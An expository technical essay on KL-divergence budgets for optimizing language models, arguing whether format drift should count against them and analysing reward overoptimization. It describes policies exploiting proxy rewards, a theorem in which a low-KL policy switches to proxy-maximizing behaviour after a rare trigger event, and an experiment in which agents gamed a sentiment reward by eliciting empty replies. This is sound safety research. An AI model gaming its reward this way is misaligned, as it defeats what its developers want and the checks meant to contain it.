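# Whether format and style drift should count against a KL optimization budget

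## What a KL budget is and what it leaves uncharged

A KL budget limits how far a language model may move from a reference version of itself while its developers optimize it against a score. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers set such limits because the score only approximates what they want, and optimizing too hard for it tends to make the model worse by the standard they care about. Much of what a language model learns in becoming an assistant is format, such as answering in turns, greeting the user, using lists, and keeping to a certain length and tone. KL divergence registers these changes together with changes in what the model asserts or agrees to do, so anyone who sets a budget also takes a position, usually by default, on whether format counts against it.

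### The models and the two ways of optimizing

Developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This produces the *base model*, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may answer or may add more questions, as in a quiz. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the base model on example responses to prompts, producing the *SFT model*, which responds to what it is asked. Every example response has both content and a format, so the model learns both at once.

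Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a *reward model* on these comparisons, typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the *proxy reward*. A response's *true utility* is how well it does what the developers want, which nobody can compute directly.

Most studies optimize against the proxy reward in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The usual algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimization (PPO). In *best-of-n* sampling, the weights don't change. The system draws n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Both procedures yield a new *policy*, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses.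 Developers measure the new policy's divergence from a *reference policy*, usually the SFT model.

With either procedure, true utility can rise with the proxy reward for a while, then level off and fall while the proxy reward keeps climbing. This failure is *overoptimization*, a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert considers the problem unavoidable because the reward is itself a learned model and never fully describes the goal.

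### KL divergence, with a greeting as the example

Write π for the new policy and π_ref for the reference policy. For a given prompt,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

and researchers then average over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts probability on responses that the reference policy seldom gives.

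Suppose the reference policy opens half its responses with a greeting and the new policy opens 90 percent of them that way, while the rest of the response, with or without a greeting before it, follows the same distribution as before. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the new policy always greeted, the divergence would be log 2, about 0.69 nats. It would rise to log 100, about 4.6 nats, if the reference policy greeted only one time in a hundred, and would be infinite if the reference policy never greeted. These figures depend only on the probabilities, so they would be the same if the greeting were replaced by a false medical claim.

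### What the limit guarantees

With a budget of K nats, the goal is to find the policy with the highest average proxy reward among those whose divergence from the reference policy is at most K. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward instead of imposing a hard limit. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates the ideal solution to that penalized problem, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by an exponential of the proxy reward, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1.

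Let e be the proxy's error on a response, meaning its proxy reward minus its true utility. The danger is that optimization seeks out responses with large e. Suppose that under the reference policy e is *sub-Gaussian* with variance factor σ². Informally, its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². Formally, if m is the mean error under the reference policy, the log of the average of exp(λ(e − m)) is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ. (If the tails are heavier, the guarantee weakens and can fail altogether.) Four steps then bound how far the mean error can rise:

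1. For any function h of the response, the average of h under π is at most KL(π ‖ π_ref) plus the log of the average of exp(h) under π_ref. This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality.
2. Take h = λ(e − m) for some positive λ. The sub-Gaussian assumption caps the second term at λ²σ²/2.
3. Divide by λ. The mean error rises by at most KL/λ + λσ²/2.
4. The choice λ = √(2KL)/σ makes that sum as small as it can be, and the result is

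rise in mean error ≤ √(2σ²·KL).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves the inequality for the reward, but the proof uses nothing specific to rewards, so it also holds for the proxy's error. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows that if all errors lie in an interval of width w, the mean error can change by at most w√(KL/2). This is the same bound, because any quantity confined to such an interval is sub-Gaussian with variance factor w²/4.

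True utility is proxy reward minus error. A policy that gains G in average proxy reward therefore gains at least G − √(2σ²·KL) in true utility, a lower bound that may be negative. With σ = 1, a budget of 6 nats allows the mean error to rise by about 3.5, and a budget of 10 nats by about 4.5. Because of the square root, the first nat allows a rise of 1.4 and the tenth only 0.23, so it matters a good deal where the counting starts.

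The same inequality limits how common a rare event can become. Let A be some set of responses, say those that contain working instructions for a poison, and let q be its probability under the reference policy. Set h to log(1/q) on A and to zero elsewhere. The average of exp(h) under the reference policy is then (1 − q) + 1, which is less than 2, and the inequality gives

probability of A under π ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/q).

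If an event has a probability q of one in a million under the reference policy, a budget of 1 nat caps its new probability at about 12 percent, and a budget of 6 nats caps it at about 48 percent. The second cap is weak, and a policy can reach it by producing the event 48 percent of the time and otherwise copying the reference policy, for a divergence of just under 6 nats. Best-of-n with n = 1,000 also has a divergence of about 6 nats, but it cannot multiply the probability of any response by more than n, so the event's probability stays at or below one in a thousand. The same budget therefore allows a much larger increase in a rare event's probability when a method can reshape the distribution freely than when it only picks among samples.

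Neither derivation depends on what the divergence consists of, so a nat of divergence from greetings counts the same in both bounds as a nat from false claims. The bounds do depend on σ² and q, which are properties of the reference policy.

### Where the budget comes from

The habit of treating KL divergence as a resource that optimization spends goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to plot true utility against divergence, but that would have taken many human labels, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of those labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized policies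 against the proxies, using best-of-n and PPO, and tracked the gold score.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed two curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- RL: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast the score climbs, and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the divergence. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so policies could be optimized further against them before the score fell, and more comparison data also helped. Policy size mattered surprisingly little, and models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues add that the formula for the RL curve probably fails near zero, where its slope is infinite.

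The horizontal axis for best-of-n came from the formula KL = log n − (n−1)/n. If the reference policy's possible responses to a prompt are ranked by proxy reward, with u running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, a single draw is uniform in u and the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, where log u averages −1/n, so it equals log n − (n−1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL of about 6 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10. If a model that used to greet one time in a hundred learns always to greet, the divergence is 4.6 nats, the same as from choosing the best of about 270 responses.

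Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, and the prediction held up. That is better evidence than a curve fitted after the fact, but it still concerns only one gold model. The set-up captures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but leaves out the gap between an annotator's labels and what people want.

Gao and colleagues found that RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, and they conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. They also note that a policy can change in ways orthogonal to the reward, which adds divergence without changing the proxy or gold score. Within one method, they found divergence a good guide to where the gold score would peak. They ran most of their RL without a KL penalty. Adding one did not improve the gold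 score at a given divergence and worked much like stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

The best-of-n formula turned out to be an upper bound on the true divergence. Beirami and colleagues show this with a reference policy that has two equally likely outputs, one of which the reward prefers. The true divergence of best-of-n then never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit and gives nearly 6 at n = 1,000. The two agree when every response is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one, roughly when n² times the largest response probability is far below 1. Long responses normally meet that condition, but short ones may not. Gao and colleagues sampled "A sponge" as one answer to a riddle, and at n = 60,000 the condition requires every answer to be rarer than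 about one in four billion. The 10 nats at the far end of their axis are therefore an upper bound, probably a close one for most prompts. Mroueh later proved the inequality under weaker assumptions about the reward model.

The square-root growth has held up better. By Mroueh's bound, √KL is the fastest growth that sub-Gaussian rewards allow, whatever the algorithm. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how large a budget a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the budget, so the budget should grow with log M. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and took the peak gold score for each. For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2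 percent of the variation in those peaks, against 57 percent for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence for logarithmic growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact square root. With logarithmic growth, 500 times as much preference data supports about 6 more nats. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates RL, but they didn't train a policy by RL, where Gao and colleagues had found that divergence behaves differently.

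The well-known hump in the curve does not always appear. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, cite a theoretical result that best-of-n overoptimizes at large n when the reward model's estimation error is fixed. Wahi, summarizing 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues, lists other shapes that are possible under stated conditions: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery. For instance, best-of-n does no harm at any n if the proxy reward is true utility plus a constant.

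Wahi also constructs a case in which the policy closer to the reference exploits the proxy more. The reference policy chooses equally among three worthless outputs, and the proxy wrongly gives one of them full marks. A policy 0.28 nats away moves probability off the overrated output, while one only 0.013 nats away moves probability onto it. A KL budget caps the damage, but the distances of two policies within the budget don't show which one exploits the proxy more.

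### Where the counting starts

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, every initial policy was a GPT-3 model fine-tuned for two epochs on human demonstrations. They measured divergence from this SFT model and shifted each reward scale so that the SFT model's average score was zero. A budget based on their curves therefore leaves out any divergence between the base model and the SFT model.

Later descriptions of the starting point are imprecise. Lambert writes of distance from "the original model before training", which a newcomer could easily take to mean the base model. Aouad and colleagues describe the earlier curves as measuring divergence from the "pre-trained policy". Their own reference policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, is already tuned to follow instructions, so they also measure KL from a point some way past the base model.

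A budget of 6 nats calibrated from an SFT model has no fixed equivalent measured from the base model, and adding a constant would not convert it. In the greeting example, suppose the base model greets in 1 percent of responses, the SFT model in 50 percent and the optimized model in 90 percent. The KL divergence is 1.61 nats for the step from the base model to the SFT model and 0.37 nats for the step from there to the optimized model, a total of 1.98 nats. Measured directly from the base model, the optimized model's KL divergence is 3.82 nats.

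### Two decisions that share one name

Developers can cause format drift while building the reference policy or while optimizing the proxy reward. Discussions of whether format drift should count often conflate the two, although different reasons apply to each.

Supervised fine-tuning imitates examples. No reward model ranks the responses, so the proxy's errors don't affect the result, and the model picks up its format from whoever wrote the examples. The risk at this stage is that the reference policy itself is worse than its developers think. Suppose fine-tuning has raised the probability of some harmful response from one in a million to one in a hundred. A later budget of 3 nats would have capped that response at 27 percent starting from the base model's rate, but now caps it at 80 percent. The budget doesn't count the change from fine-tuning because it happened before the counting began.

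If the reward model favours greetings or long answers, optimization will make the policy produce more of them, and this shift uses the same KL budget as any change in content. Neither bound exempts changes in format, so exempting them requires some reason to believe that the reward model's errors are not correlated with format.

Gao and colleagues count none of the drift that occurs while the reference policy is being built, even drift in content, and all of the drift that occurs during optimization. A rule that counted content drift and exempted format drift at both stages would therefore be stricter than current practice about supervised fine-tuning and more lenient about RL and best-of-n.

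## The case for leaving format drift out

Most of the case for exempting format drift concerns supervised fine-tuning, which current practice already leaves out of the budget. Two of the three arguments are about why fine-tuning is less dangerous than its divergence suggests. The third is an objection to the nat as a unit, and if it held everywhere, it would apply to RL and best-of-n too.

### Imitation does not search for proxy reward

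The bound √(2σ²·KL) on the rise in the proxy's mean error is a worst case. A policy gets near it only by reweighting responses roughly in proportion to exp(λe), which moves probability towards the responses the proxy overrates most. Optimization against the proxy does a version of this as a side effect. Supervised fine-tuning moves probability towards the demonstrations instead. Its loss is the average of −log π(y*) over demonstrations y*, with no term for the proxy reward. If the model imitated its demonstrators perfectly, the proxy's mean error would equal its mean error on the demonstrators' text. That might be higher than on the base model's text, but the training does not select for higher error.

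Describing supervised fine-tuning as a kind of RL doesn't weaken the argument, because the reward is agreement with a demonstration, not the proxy's score. *GFT* (2026) shows that the fine-tuning gradient is a policy gradient in which a response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, with each sample weighted by 1/π(y).

Developers usually train the reward model after fine-tuning, on responses that the SFT model wrote. Gao and colleagues built their comparisons from the policy's own responses, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the same sequence. The reward model's scores become less trustworthy as a policy moves away from the kind of text the SFT model produces. Divergence from the SFT model measures this movement better than divergence from the base model would, because the reward model was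 trained on few of the base model's responses.

Statistical learning theory has a close parallel in PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). These cap the true error rate of a classifier whose weights come at random from some distribution Q. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, use this version, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

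true error ≤ (1/β) × (error on the sample) + [KL(Q ‖ P) + log(1/δ)] / [2β(1 − β)n]

Here n is the number of examples in the sample, β is a constant between 0 and 1, and P is a distribution over weights called the prior. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) notes that the prior must be independent of the sample used to compute the bound, but it can depend on other data. A researcher can therefore set aside m examples, train the prior on them in any way, and compute the bound on the remaining n − m. The KL term does not include the distance the prior moved during that training. The drawback is a smaller sample, with n − m replacing n in the bound, though the final classifier can still learn from all n examples.

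Suppose β = 1/2, δ = 0.05 and there are 10,000 examples. If Q ends up 5,000 nats from a generic prior, the KL term alone is 1.0, and the bound is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. Training the prior on half the examples lowers the term to 0.04 if Q ends up 100 nats from that prior. Dziugaite and colleagues construct a problem with 100 examples in which even the best possible prior chosen without data gives a bound above 1, while a prior based on the first 24 examples gives about 0.15. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they obtained a bound of 11 percent, compared with the previous best published figure of 46 percent.

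In this analogy, the SFT model corresponds to the prior, the optimized policy to Q, and the annotators' comparisons to the sample. Gao and colleagues similarly describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. If the demonstrations and comparisons are separate data, the distance covered in fine-tuning ought not to count against the budget. This would exempt content drift as well as format drift, which is broader than an exemption for format has to be.

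The parallel is imperfect because PAC-Bayes bounds deal with sampling noise, which is independent across separate samples, while a reward model also has systematic errors. Annotators who overrate confident answers will overrate them in every batch, and if the same people write the demonstrations, they may write confidently too. Splitting the data doesn't remove a bias that both halves share. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) compares bounds that use a learned prior with a simple held-out test of the prior by itself, and concludes that the strength of the bounds comes almost entirely from how good the prior already was. For language models, this means that someone has to test the SFT model directly, because a KL budget measured from that model contains no information about its quality.

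The main limit of the no-selection argument is that it fails when developers choose demonstrations by proxy reward, as they often do. *Agent Q* (2024) describes the growing popularity of methods that sample responses, discard the weaker ones according to a reward model or an automatic checker, and then run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the rest. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the distribution that such training imitates, in which each response's original probability is multiplied by its reward if that reward is positive. Ordinary fine-tuning is the special case where every reward is +1 and the data don't depend on the model. As *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) summarizes it, Qin and Springenberg's *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that such training raises a lower bound on the RL objective, and that the bound loosens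 as the model moves away from the reference policy.

The amount of hidden optimization can be large. Suppose developers draw 100 responses per prompt, keep the one with the highest proxy reward, and fine-tune until the model imitates those responses exactly. The new SFT model is a best-of-100 policy, about 3.6 nats from the original model. If they apply best-of-1,000 to it with the same reward model, the result is the best of 100,000 draws from the original model. A budget measured from the SFT model includes only 5.9 of the 10.5 nats of total selection against this reward model.

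Demonstrations that people write from scratch are also only one of several sources of fine-tuning data. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that search for information and write reports, explains that collecting expert examples by hand is slow and expensive, so builders fine-tune on the outputs of stronger models, such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, or on the model's own outputs. If the stronger model learned to exploit a reward model during its own training, a model that imitates it can learn to do the same. Imitation can fail even without a reward model. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that learn from a larger "teacher" model, which is itself an imperfect guide to what developers want. It found that students trained on a fixed dataset overfitted the teacher's imperfections. Generating new data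 during training countered this effectively, and the diversity of the data was the key factor.

Wolf and colleagues provide some evidence of what happens when a reference policy has already absorbed a reward model's errors. They ran four rounds of RL on a 410-million-parameter policy, collecting new labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model and retraining the proxy each time. When every round began from the SFT model, the gold score improved from round to round. When each round began from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized early and never recovered, and its average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute part of this to the policy's shrinking variety of responses. The result is only suggestive here, because the models are small and the bad starting points came from RL rather than filtered fine-tuning. It is still evidence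 against the idea that a new reward model undoes the effects of the old one's errors.

### Fine-tuning as conditioning

A base model already writes some helpful dialogue among everything else it writes. Perhaps fine-tuning mainly tells it which kind of text it is in. Let E be the event "this is a helpful dialogue", and let p(E) be the probability that the base model's response to a prompt belongs to it. Conditioning on E removes every response outside E and rescales the rest, so that p(y | E) = p(y)/p(E) for each y in E. The ratio of new to old probability is then 1/p(E) for every surviving response. KL divergence is the average log of that ratio, so

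KL(p(· | E) ‖ p) = −log p(E).

If one response in a hundred is in E, conditioning on E adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence but doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses within E. If the base model's helpful dialogues gave the right dose of a drug nine times as often as a wrong one, the conditioned model's do too. Ideally, format drift would look like this. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) offers some support, finding that most of the tokens that shift between base and tuned models are stylistic.

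If the SFT model really were the base model conditioned on E, the choice of starting point would matter very little. For any later policy π that stays inside E,

KL(π ‖ p) = KL(π ‖ p(· | E)) − log p(E).

For these policies, the divergence from the base model equals the divergence from the SFT model plus a constant. A penalty measured from either model would therefore lead to the same optimum among them, and adding the constant to a hard budget measured from the SFT model would give the equivalent budget measured from the base model. The conversion failed in the earlier greeting example because that SFT model greeted in only half its responses, so it was not a conditioned version of the base model.

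Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, extend the picture to optimization. Write π₀ for the reference policy, r for the reward and β for the weight on the KL penalty (a different β from the one in the PAC-Bayes bound). The ideal solution to the penalized problem, already described in words, is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the rescaling constant. Solving this for r(y) and substituting into the penalized objective gives

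average reward − β·KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that it is the standard justification for variational inference, a way of approximating Bayesian updates. The optimum has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. If the requirement is yes-or-no, the evidence term becomes 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for the rest, which means conditioning the reference policy on the response being acceptable. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse.

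On the Bayesian reading, a developer updates the base model first on "this is a helpful dialogue" and then on the reward model's evidence. The reward model's errors enter only in the second update, so a budget meant to contain them can start there. Gao and colleagues use the same idea to suggest why their larger policy overoptimized no more than the smaller one. The extra size may only have improved the prior, which models how human demonstrators write. The Bayesian reading does not settle which model should be the prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses it with the pretrained model as the prior. Korbak and colleagues also concede that it doesn't yet explain why reward grows in proportion to √KL during training.

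The main limit of the conditioning argument is what the entry fee can buy. For a set A of bad outputs, Bayes' rule gives

p(A | E) = p(A) × p(E | A) / p(E).

The multiplier is 1 if bad outputs are as common in helpful dialogue as in other text, and 1/p(E) if they occur only in helpful dialogue. If p(E) = 0.01, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats and the multiplier can be as high as 100. Suppose one base-model response in 10,000 falsely reassures a patient, always in the voice of a helpful adviser. After conditioning, the rate is one in 100, even though fine-tuning selected only for the kind of text.

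A defender can fairly answer that false reassurance is no more common among helpful dialogues than it was before, and that nobody planned to release the base model. The defender can add that conditioning can raise the probability of a rare event much less than an arbitrary change of the same size can. If an event has a probability of one in a million, the general bound at 4.6 nats allows it to rise to 38 percent, while conditioning can raise it only to one in ten thousand. But users still encounter the raised rate, and any later budget starts from it.

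Much also depends on what "helpful" means. If it means that an annotator would judge the response helpful, E includes some responses because they mislead annotators. In the extreme case, E would be the one percent of responses that the proxy overrates most. With normally distributed errors, conditioning on that E raises the mean error by 2.7σ, close to the 3.0σ that the general bound allows for any policy 4.6 nats away. Protection therefore depends on choosing an E that has little to do with the proxy's errors, and on fine-tuning that resembles conditioning. Demonstrations can also teach a model to assert things that its base model rarely asserted in any dialogue.

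### KL divergence overcharges format

Chat models end each response with a special token, which the surrounding software uses as a signal to stop generating and give the user the next turn. A base model is unlikely to produce this token. Suppose it gives the token a probability of 0.000001 at the point where a response should end, and fine-tuning raises that probability to 1. That change alone adds log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, to the KL divergence.

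Best-of-n reaches 13.8 nats when n is about 2.7 million, which is far heavier selection than Gao and colleagues tried. Keeping the best of 2.7 million responses strongly favors any that the reward model overrates. Teaching a model to stop at the end of its answer involves no such selection, yet the general bound allows the mean error to rise by 5.3σ in both cases.

The KL from the end-of-turn marker also depends on an arbitrary choice of symbol. If the developers had used a blank line and a speaker's name instead, the base model might have given that marker a probability of 10 percent, and making it certain would have added 2.3 nats. That is 11.5 nats less than the marker they chose, and the conversations would read the same to the user.

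The end-of-turn token is a plausible example of the changes that Gao and colleagues call orthogonal to the reward. Other experiments show that a large divergence need not mean a bad policy. In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the gold score dropped below zero beyond about 200 nats, but after four rounds of retraining the proxy on accumulated labels, it stayed positive even at high divergence. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to score cautiously and reports good results from policies with high KL divergence, although such policies are usually thought to be prone to exploiting the reward. Both experiments changed the reward model and did not isolate format, so they support the claim that the utility lost per nat is not fixed, but they don't establish whether format drift loses less utility per nat than other changes.

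In their remark about orthogonal changes, Gao and colleagues also note that extremely small but well-aimed changes could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. This is the main limit of the argument that KL overcounts format drift. Suppose a policy copies the reference policy except on one prompt in a thousand, where it always gives a harmful response that the reference policy would give one time in a million. The divergence on those prompts is 13.8 nats, but the average over all prompts is only 0.014 nats, a thousandth of the divergence from the end-of-turn token. Leaving that token out makes the KL total a better measure of content drift but doesn't make the remaining divergence any safer. A developer who then raises the budget for content could lose more than the correction gained.

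The argument is also much weaker for RL and best-of-n than for fine-tuning. In the formula for π*, two responses with equal proxy reward keep their relative probabilities, so an ideal optimizer leaves alone any format feature that doesn't affect the proxy reward. If greetings or lists become more common during optimization, either the proxy favours them, perhaps because they correlate with something else it favours, or the training algorithm has drifted for reasons unrelated to the reward. This unrelated drift may be considerable, since RL used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, but Gao and colleagues did not divide the excess into format and content. An end-of-turn token learned from demonstrations is a good candidate for exemption, unlike a tendency to write long lists that a policy acquires while its proxy reward is rising.

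## The case for counting all drift

A KL budget keeps the optimized policy near its reference policy, whether or not the reference is good. Developers may have good reasons to trust the base model in some respect, for instance because they removed a class of dangerous material from its training text or because they trust the people whose writing it imitates. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then produces a different model, and a budget measured from the SFT model preserves that model's properties, good or bad. Those who would count all drift object that developers who measure from the SFT model are trusting it for reasons that were established for the base model.

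### What one nat permits

The formula (KL + log 2) / log(1/q) slightly overstates how common a rare event can become. For the exact cap, sort all responses into a set A and everything else. Sorting into groups can only lower the KL divergence, so if A has probability q under the reference policy and p under the new policy,

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The cap is the largest p that satisfies this. Suppose the budget is 1 nat and A is some harmful behaviour. If the reference policy shows it once in a million samples, the cap is about 9.5 percent. If fine-tuning has raised the rate to once in a thousand, the cap is about 22 percent. (The looser formula gives 12 and 25 percent.)

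A policy would reach one of these upper limits only by using the whole budget on that single behaviour, and optimization would push it that far only if the proxy reward strongly favoured the behaviour. Best-of-6, which uses 0.96 nats, could raise the higher starting rate to at most 0.6 percent.

The cap describes the worst policy within a hard KL limit, and it rises by a factor of only 2.3 when the starting rate rises a thousandfold. With a KL penalty instead of a hard limit, a change in the reference policy's odds carries over in full. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, derives this from the formula for the ideal penalized policy. Under that policy, the odds between any two outputs equal their odds under the reference policy, multiplied by an exponential of their difference in proxy reward. If fine-tuning has made a harmful response a thousand times more likely relative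 to a safe one, the ideal policy's odds are also a thousand times higher, given the same penalty and reward model.

### Why two short steps can make a long one

It is tempting to think that if fine-tuning moved the model only a little, and optimization moved it only a little more, the result must still be close to the base model. For any response y,

log[π(y)/base(y)] = log[π(y)/SFT(y)] + log[SFT(y)/base(y)].

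Averaging both sides over responses drawn from π gives

KL(π ‖ base) = KL(π ‖ SFT) + the average under π of log[SFT(y)/base(y)].

The last term averages over the optimized policy's responses, so it differs from KL(SFT ‖ base), which averages over the SFT model's responses. A response that fine-tuning made much more likely but left rare adds almost nothing to KL(SFT ‖ base), yet it adds a great deal to the last term once optimization has made it common.

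Suppose fine-tuning only raises the rate of the harmful behaviour from one in a million samples to one in a thousand. The SFT model is then 0.006 nats from the base model, a distance few developers would bother to record. A policy that moves 1 nat from the SFT model to reach the 22 percent cap is about 2.5 nats from the base model, and the last term accounts for 1.5 of them. The same term explains why steps of 1.61 and 0.37 nats in the greeting example led to a policy 3.82 nats from the base model. The term can also be negative, for example when optimization reverses something that fine-tuning did.

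KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two policies can each be close to a third and still be far from each other. Proposition 1 of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case involving a trusted policy, an imitation of it, and a proposed policy. The trusted and proposed policies can both be within ε of the imitation, however small ε is, while the proposed policy's divergence from the trusted one is infinite.

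The proof needs only one action that the trusted person never takes. Suppose the imitation takes it once in 200 times and the proposed policy copies the imitation exactly. The trusted person's divergence from the imitation is then 0.005 nats, and the proposed policy's is zero. But the proposed policy's divergence from the trusted person is infinite, because it sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

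Training on someone's text reduces KL(person ‖ model), but a safety argument requires the reverse divergence, KL(policy ‖ person), to be small. Imitation doesn't ensure this, because KL(person ‖ model) is large when the model gives little probability to things the person writes, and hardly changes if the model gives a little probability to things the person would never write. The problem can arise when a base model imitates the writers of its training text, and again when an SFT model imitates its demonstrators.

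### Why a simple bad policy may be cheap

Cohen and colleagues' main result, Theorem 1, explains how an optimizer might exploit the gap. It concerns an idealized imitator that predicts the next action by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every program that could explain the actions seen so far. Simpler programs get more weight, with each extra bit of program length halving the initial weight. An agent then maximizes a utility function, which is only a proxy for what its designers want, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from this imitator.

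The argument runs as follows.

1. Choose an event E that has never happened so far and is simple to describe.
2. Take any program in the imitator's mixture and write a variant that behaves identically until E happens, then switches to a policy that nearly maximizes the utility function.
3. The variant needs extra code to recognize E, specify the utility function, set a target for how much utility to reach, and run the search. Call the extra length Δ bits. The variant's initial weight is then at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
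4. Because E has never happened, the two programs have made the same predictions about everything in the training data. The data therefore can't favour one over the other, and the ratio of their weights stays the same.
5. The same holds for every program in the mixture. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on programs that switch to the near-optimal policy.
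6. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. The log ratio is at most Δ log 2, and so is the KL divergence.

(The theorem as printed has Δ/log 2, which is looser but also true.) If Δ were 40 bits, a KL budget of about 28 nats would allow near-optimal behaviour for the rest of the agent's life. Because divergence adds up over time, a policy can also copy the imitator until E happens, using almost none of its budget, and then use all that remains.

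More training data barely helps. A larger dataset contains more of the simple events, so E has to be more complex to be unprecedented. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that were missing from enormous datasets.

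The theorem proves that a low-KL policy exists, but not that training would find it. Calling that policy harmful also assumes that near-maximal utility by the designers' imperfect measure is bad by their real one. Real language models are not ideal Bayesian reasoners, and nobody knows Δ for any of them. If Δ is thousands of bits, which is possible, a budget of 10 nats would be far too small.

The result also gives less support to the base model as a starting point than it may appear to, because a base model is itself an imitator, and measuring from it does not restore a guarantee about the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues instead propose a reference policy that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently plausible explanation of the data. If the true explanation is among them, this policy never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would,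 so any budget measured from it also holds for that person. However, the probabilities may sum to less than 1, in which case the system has to ask for help with the remainder, and no one yet has a practical way to build such a policy.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which an agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B's base model wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

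They first tried the usual fixed KL penalty, but either the agent found a strategy whose high rewards outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was strong enough to stop the agent learning anything. So they designed the policy network to keep to a total KL budget for the whole episode, and raised that budget gradually during training to 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it got much less reward than the others.

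The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher sent an empty line, the student replied with one too, which the classifier rated neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty lines were improbable at first, so the agents used a lot of KL on the first few. Once the transcript contained a run of empty lines, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, and continuing added very little KL. The 10-nat agents used most of their budget on the same strategy and were only partly successful.

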